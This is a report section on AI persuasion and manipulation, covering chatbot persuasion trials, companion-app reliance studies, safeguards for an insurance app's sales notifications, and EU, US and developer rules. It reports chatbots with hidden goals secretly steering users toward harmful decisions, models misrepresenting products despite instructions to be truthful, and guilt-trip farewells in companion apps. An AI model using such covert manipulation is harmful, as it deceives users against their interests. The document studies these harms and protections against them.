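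Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated what it would cost to win supporters with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting people to talk to it and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If each conversation has the same lasting effect as in their survey, about 5 percentage points, it takes 20 conversations to win one supporter, which costs $74. Paying people $1 to take part reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through a survey website reduced it to $48. The researchers estimated that winning a supporter with ordinary video adverts costs $100.

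That comparison depends heavily on Chen, Kalla and colleagues' assumption that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the survey, but that video adverts would have only 1% of their survey effect. The 1% was the lowest guess from the 12 experts they had asked about the adverts, and the median was 14%. At 14%, winning a supporter by video would cost about $7, far less than by chatbot. The chatbot would also have been hard to use on a large scale, since only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1 sent the chatbot more than one message.

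The chatbots in that study did about as well as campaign adverts, but models have become more persuasive since then. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested later models in experiments with 19,145 people. On cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advert. Greater persuasiveness makes each conversation more useful to a campaign, but it doesn't make people more willing to start one.

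Public dislike may also limit the use of AI in campaigns. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge descriptions of campaign contact. The contact came from either a person or a chatbot, and aimed either to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people rated contact by AI as less acceptable than contact by a person and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. Openly trying to persuade people, rather than inform them, had similar effects.

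However, using AI did not clearly make people less willing to take part. Disapproval also may not protect people from being persuaded once they are in a conversation. In the 2025 study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

The argument about attention is strong for political campaigns but much weaker for an insurance app that can already send its customers notifications, or for companion apps, whose users start the conversations themselves. Laboratory studies still exaggerate how closely people read in these cases, because a customer may look at an alert for only two seconds, while a participant would spend several minutes with a chatbot.

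Trials can also underestimate the effect of messages on some people. Sabour and colleagues excluded volunteers who reported mental or physical health conditions, for good ethical reasons, but real products don't screen users this way. Trials with new users also miss the effects of any attachment that builds up over months. The average effect on healthy new users is therefore a poor estimate of the effect on an anxious regular user.

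### Emotional reliance over several weeks

A single session can't show whether people come to rely on a chatbot, so some researchers have run trials that last for weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports the largest trial described here, which had about 3,500 participants and lasted a month. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it act more or less like a companion, then assigned people to different versions.

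According to Gausen, people wanted more AI companionship as the month went on, even though they enjoyed it less. They became most attached to versions that were only moderately inclined to act like a companion. Emotional conversations improved people's mood at the time but brought no lasting benefit to their wellbeing or social lives. A company that tracked only how often people came back would have counted the rising demand as a success.

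Repetition seems to matter for attachment, since a single exposure had no detectable effect a month later. When participants could say goodbye to the AI, 44% did, and they reported more distress at the separation. People who felt more distress also planned to seek more AI companionship, but this is only a correlation, and loneliness could cause both.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to a type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation, and followed them for four weeks. Talking about personal topics made people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. Participants chose how much to use it, so heavy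 use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which describes the same experiment, lists comparisons between kinds of chatbot and kinds of conversation, but none between using a chatbot and not using one. The trial can therefore show that one design is worse than another, but not whether chatbots as a whole make people lonelier.

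*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that can address that question because its control group played word games instead of chatting with the companion app Replika. Both groups had a daily task on a screen, so any difference between them is more likely to come from the companionship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* appears to summarise the same trial, mentioned earlier, in which the games were more habit-forming.

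None of these trials isolated the effect of manipulative messages. To do that, researchers could give everyone the same AI companion for a month and randomly assign people to receive either a plain farewell or a guilt trip when they say goodbye. They would need to measure reliance, loneliness and time spent with friends, as well as app use. They would also need a rule for stopping early if participants became distressed, because a debriefing at the end may not undo a month of attachment.

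## Limiting the harm: safeguards, laws and developer rules

A company that finds manipulation in its messages will need different safeguards for claims, timing and emotion. The insurance app could use six safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it would change | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against company records | Stops "Only three policies left" and corrects "Covers all flood damage" | Ten accurate messages in eighteen minutes |
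| A cap on messages | Two messages instead of eleven | What those two messages say |
| Quiet hours | Holds a late-night sales message until morning | A burst at noon |
| A delay before payment | Gives the customer a night to compare prices and read the exclusions | A false belief that she never thinks to check |
| A filter for manipulative cues | Stops "Picture your children's faces when the water comes in" | Tactics that the rubric leaves out |
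| A reward that counts opt-outs, complaints and regret | Makes the plain draft more likely to win | Customers who never find out that someone misled them |

### Checking claims before sending

A claim check compares each draft with the company's own records before the app sends it. Agrawal considers this check essential because a model can invent a discount or a delivery time even when it is given the right records, but reports no trial of the proposed design. El and Zou's experiments provide a better argument for a separate check, because models still misrepresented products when instructed to be truthful.

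Agrawal warns that a check that is too strict lets through only safe, dull messages, while one that is too loose lets errors through. Bengio and colleagues note that training a model to be truthful can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect. For example, if the insurer trained its writing model on the check's results, the model might learn to write more lines like "Buy cover in two minutes", which is accurate but hides the waiting period.

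Some messages are safer without AI-generated text. Agrawal argues that fixed templates work better than AI for password resets, delivery confirmations and fraud warnings, which each convey one plain fact. An insurer could also use a template to offer flood cover during a flood warning. It would write the offer once, have someone check it, and let software fill in only the price, exclusions and start date.

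### Caps, quiet hours and delays

A cap of two messages a day would remove most of the insurance burst and, on the curve that Fazio and colleagues fitted, most of what repetition adds to belief. But a cap makes the choice of message more important. The app's ranking system will pick the two messages with the highest scores, and those may be the false shortage and the warning about losing everything.

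The evidence for message caps is weak. Agrawal credits personalised limits at LinkedIn with reducing the number of users who left, but Agrawal's survey described PushGen incorrectly, so this claim needs checking against the original paper. Even if it is right, it does not show that caps prevent manipulation.

To work, a cap on messages should count push notifications, texts and emails together, and it should fall to zero once the customer says no. Caps and quiet hours also need an exception for safety messages. A sales team will be tempted to use that exception for promotions, so one workable rule is to ban prices and purchase links from messages sent under it.

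No trial has directly tested a delay before payment either. The best indirect support comes from Ye and colleagues, who found that repetition had little effect on people who had judged a statement's truth when they first saw it. Waiting a night gives the customer a chance to make that judgement, though it doesn't force her to. The potential harm from the delay depends on the insurance policy. If the policy has a 14-day waiting period, buying a day later moves the start of cover from day 14 to day 15. If cover starts at once, her house could flood overnight while uninsured, and a right to cancel for free would serve her better.

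### Filtering for emotion and changing the reward

An app can use an LLM judge to check each draft message for manipulative cues before sending it. At the error rates in the earlier audit example, more than half of the flagged drafts would be harmless, so rewriting flagged drafts makes more sense than deleting them.

Real judges may do much worse on subtle messages. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two researchers labelled the tactics in 100 replies from a chatbot with a hidden goal. They agreed with each other moderately at best (kappa from 0.35 to 0.49), and an LLM classifier hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). A filter can probably catch an obvious guilt trip, but a company shouldn't assume that every message that passes is free of manipulation.

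The other approach is to change what the ranking system learns to prefer. A simple version subtracts bad outcomes from taps:

score = taps − w × (opt-outs + complaints + regretted purchases)

Here w is the number of taps that one bad outcome cancels. Suppose that, for every 1,000 customers, the plain draft gets 30 taps and 3 bad outcomes, and the shortage draft gets 40 taps and 9 bad outcomes. If w is 1, the shortage draft scores 31 and the plain draft scores 27. If w is 3, the shortage draft scores 13 and the plain draft scores 21. The plain draft scores higher once w passes about 1.7, so a company can adopt this formula, choose a low weight, and keep sending the same messages.

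Agrawal recommends treating opt-outs, mutes and complaints as hard limits rather than as part of a weighted score, where enough taps can make up for any number of complaints. A limit of five bad outcomes per thousand rules out the shortage draft however many taps it gets. With either method, the company should calculate the figures separately for customers in difficulty.

Regret is the hardest of these outcomes to measure and probably the most useful. Bengio and colleagues point out that training a model to promote wellbeing means choosing between what users want in the moment and what they would want after reflection. Clicks measure the first, and the insurer could measure the second by asking a random sample of buyers, after they have read the exclusions, whether they would buy again. This would still miss the customer who believes that her policy covers everything, because she has nothing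 to regret until she has a flood that it doesn't cover. It would also miss the companion apps' "one more thing" messages, which kept people on the apps longest and annoyed them least.

### Labels and warnings

These safeguards all depend on a company wanting to use them, so researchers have tested protections on the user's side. The simplest, a label, does not seem to work.

Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers randomly labelled it as the work of an expert AI or a human expert, or left it unlabelled. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that the texts moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average and that the label made no significant difference, though 92% of participants believed it.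 The data are from 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. The texts were also factual and logical, so readers had little reason to discount them. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues also found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether or not it disclosed that it was an AI.

Warning people about an AI model's possible motives works better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. All participants then talked to a model that was trying to change their mind. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

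In the two experiments combined, the warning reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). It did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the model would argue for made no clear difference.

The reduction is smaller than it sounds, at about 2 points on a 100-point scale in the pooled results. People without a warning moved by 8.4 points on average. Two is less than half of 8.4, but the averages weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 figure is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3). In the second experiment alone, the general warning's effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

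It makes sense that a warning would help where a label doesn't, because being told that a message may be one-sided gives readers a reason to doubt its argument, and being told that an AI wrote it does not. However, nobody has compared the two directly, since the label study used short texts and the warning study used conversations. Orchinik and Rand also tested people right after they read the warning, whereas customers who saw the same warning above every notification might soon stop reading it.

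### Training people and flagging tactics

Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that teaching people about AI protects them from manipulation, and noted that people who know a lot about AI are deceived as often as those who know less. A newer trial is more encouraging. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 274 Americans either watch a video on the history of AI or play a game in which they acted as the language model. Players predicted the next word, imitated model answers and chose the replies that a reward model would prefer. Each person then talked to a GPT-4o chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money with no good cause, or recommended hotels.

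The game lowered the odds of being persuaded, with an odds ratio of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). The interval only just excludes 1, and the trial was too small to show which of the three situations the game helped with. The trial also can't show how long the benefit lasts, because people encountered the chatbot in the same session as the game.

The largest effect came from an interface that points out manipulation as it happens. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a trial in which 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a subject of their choice, such as managing money. The chatbot secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions. About half of them saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged manipulative replies, and they could click to see the tactic, the exact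 words and the hidden incentive.

People with the interface moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's harmful view on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people without it. Among those with the interface, opinion of the chatbot fell more than intention to follow its advice. Many also continued the conversation as normal. About two in five of the group's messages (40.5%) contained no pushback, and fewer than one in twenty challenged the chatbot's motives.

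There are two reasons not to expect this result from a real product. First, the tags came from the chatbot's own plan, which recorded the tactic it was about to use, so they were far more accurate than any current outside tool could be. Second, the one-screen notice was a general warning much like Orchinik and Rand's, and it may account for some of the 12-point difference. The trial had no group that saw only the notice, so its effect was not measured separately.

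An insurer could build accurate flags because it can see its own prompts and ranking rules, but it has little reason to show the flags to customers. A phone maker or consumer group has more reason to show them but would have to rely on the text of the messages alone. For now, the general warning is the most practical of these protections because it needs no detector.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

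Two provisions in Article 5 of the AI Act ban manipulation by AI and have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets them. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that the guidelines are not binding and that authorities have to assess each case separately.

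Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold at once:

1. **A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.** This covers the insurer as well as the developer of its model.
2. **The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.** Subliminal ones work outside a person's awareness. Purposefully manipulative ones aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, often by exploiting biases or a situation that makes them easier to influence. Deceptive ones present false or misleading information. "Only three policies left" is deceptive.
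3. **The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour.** It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A regulator need only show that this is likely, normally for an average member of the group the system targets.
4. **The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.** The harm may fall on the person, someone else or a group.

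The second condition can be met even if nobody intends the manipulation, although philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques through training on human feedback, which could describe an app that keeps whichever notifications sell. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. However, the Commission would not treat a technique as purposeful if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent harm. The insurer's records of its claim checks and filters would then be part of its defence.

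### What counts as significant harm

Most sales messages will not meet the fourth condition. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To judge whether it is significant, the Commission considers its severity, the context and cumulative effects, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone.

A customer who pays $50 too much because of the false limit has probably not suffered significant harm. Finding thousands of customers like her would not obviously prove significant harm either, because the guidelines say that the effects on individuals should be material and significant in each case. A customer who leaves her belongings downstairs because she thinks the house is insured has a stronger claim, since destroyed property counts as physical harm. Someone who stayed to buy a policy when she should have left the house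 would have the strongest claim.

Under this condition, the law deliberately targets outcome harm and largely leaves out process harm. The Commission wants Article 5 read narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These fines have been available since 2 August 2025, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves manipulative if they comply with the law.

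Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability or specific social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to target them with unnecessary insurance policies. Serious debt or temporary unemployment can count as an economic situation, so the ban might cover an assistant that used a customer's money worries to sell to her. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can feel it, though a companion app that exploits loneliness could still breach Article 5(1)(a). Fear during a flood would presumably be treated the same way.

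Suppose the insurer corrects its text but still sends the accurate message about price and exclusions ten times in eighteen minutes. The AI Act could in principle cover this, because it applies to the system as a whole rather than to each message. The recitals include harms "that may be accumulated over time" (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), and under the guidelines, short-lived effects may become significant if they happen often. In practice the case would probably fail, because a customer who buys a suitable policy to stop her phone buzzing has good reason to complain but has not suffered a significant loss.

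The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left these two bans unchanged. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5 from 2 December 2026. They cover non-consensual sexual content and child sexual abuse material, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. Since the same date, providers of older systems have also had to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Providers of newer systems have had to do so since 2 August. Because visible labels do so little, a mark that only software can read is unlikely to make people harder to persuade, though it may help researchers trace AI-written campaigns.

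The EU has a separate, voluntary code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models. Published in July 2025, it lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers who sign should assess and limit. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It might require a developer to test how persuasive a model is before release. It places no duty on the insurer, and ten notifications about flood cover are far below the scale it describes.

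### Consumer law

Older consumer laws fit the insurance messages much better than the AI Act does. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. As the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act point out, a regulator need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a distorting way.

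The directive treats a false statement about a product's availability as misleading if it is likely to affect a purchase, which covers the claimed limit of three policies. Its blacklist of practices that are always unfair includes materially inaccurate claims about the risk to a family's safety if they don't buy, and persistent and unwanted solicitation by phone, email or other remote media. The ban on persistent solicitation is the clearest rule against a burst of individually lawful messages, since it doesn't require any message to be false. Regulators deciding whether a practice is aggressive must also consider its timing, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The insurer's best defence would be that the customer had agreed to notifications, so the outcome may depend largely on what she agreed to.

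This law can support a delay, as a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca shows. Italy's competition authority objected to the way the bank sold personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and wanted customers to have seven days between signing the two contracts. In November 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority may require time for reflection once it has found such a practice unfair, though selling the two products together is not automatically unfair. The court also accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions.

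In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. Many small losses can add up to a substantial injury, so this test is easier to meet than the EU's "significant harm" test.

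In its largest recent case, the FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and of making them go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion. The case is a useful precedent for judging a series of steps as a whole, because no single page stopped anyone from cancelling. However, it relied partly on a law about online subscriptions, and a burst of accurate alerts that customers can mute would be harder to call unfair. The FTC also has limited power over insurance, which the states mostly regulate.

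### State laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. It also requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was, and to remind users known to be minors to take a break every three hours. It allows people injured by a violation to sue.

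These laws mainly require disclosure, but the evidence on labels suggests that disclosure will do little to weaken a guilt trip. A user who hears "You're leaving already?" usually knows that she is talking to a machine. Washington State's House Bill 2225, introduced in January 2026, addresses guilt trips more directly. It targets manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged, including having a chatbot act distressed when a minor tries to leave.

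A reminder after three hours would also come too late for a burst of messages that ends within eighteen minutes. The New York and California laws exclude ordinary customer-service bots anyway, so they don't cover the insurance assistant.

### Developers' thresholds

The companies that build the models have their own rules, and they disagree about whether manipulation belongs among the most serious risks.

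In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists capabilities that require extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro, the model that Akbulut and colleagues tested, had not reached this threshold.

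OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had previously rated each model's persuasiveness, and in 2024 it gave GPT-4o's writing a "medium" rating. The revised framework covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm is immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, and its monitoring for influence campaigns.

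The evidence partly supports each company's position. Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months, so persuasion fits poorly on a list of sudden catastrophes. But models have become more persuasive, and when a company tracks a risk, it commits to testing each new model for it before release. A ban on misuse doesn't replace that test, because it doesn't measure how much a new model could change people's beliefs.

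Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for risks such as biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, but none for persuasion. In the 2024 version, the company said it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to include it. Anthropic relies instead on rules for how its model, Claude, behaves. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 forbids manipulating users against their interests, for example through false urgency, even when an operator asks for it.

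For the insurance customer, rules on model behaviour matter more than thresholds. No insurer's sales messages will cause harm on the scale that Google's and OpenAI's thresholds address, but a model that refuses to invent a shortage protects her directly. How well such rules work has to be tested, and the test of hidden sales goals by Jiang and colleagues found very large differences between models. The rules also can't stop a burst of messages, because the app may request them one at a time, and the model can't take earlier messages into account unless the prompt includes them.

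### Would strict limits block honest warnings?

The main objection to these limits is that they would also weaken messages that help people. Bengio and colleagues expect that measures against manipulation will probably also restrict beneficial uses of AI in education, emotional support and commerce. Fear appeals get people vaccinated, and a public agency may need to send several alerts in an hour. A filter that removes frightening words could remove those that persuade people to evacuate.

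The trials of user protections give the objection some support. In the study by Fan and colleagues, people who had played the training game were persuaded less often in all three situations, including the request to give to Save the Children. Those who did give chose larger amounts than donors in the comparison group ($71.81 against $62.54), and those who agreed to the request with no good cause paid less ($43.18 against $60.82). This may mean that the training made people more discerning, but the comparisons cover only people who agreed to pay, and the groups were small. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that they did not test their warning on messages that benefit people. If the warning also halves the effect of honest health advice, putting it on every chatbot would do real damage.

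The best reply is that limits should apply to methods, not to subjects or emotions. "Leave now, the river will reach your street by nine" is frightening and urgent, but if it is true, it passes both the fair-warning test and a claim check. An exception for safety messages would exempt it from caps and quiet hours. Similarly, the Commission's guidelines say lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason if the information is accurate and people remain free to choose. Honest advocacy can also work well within such limits. An AI told to give concrete facts raised more for charity than professional canvassers did.

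Checking a true message against the records does it no harm, but filters make mistakes, and a general warning makes people doubt good advice along with bad. It would therefore be sensible to check every sender's claims, but to use warnings only for systems whose operators have set them up to sell something or argue for one side. A public agency should also have people write and approve its emergency alerts in advance, so that it doesn't have to rely on a filter during a flood to judge whether the wording is too frightening.
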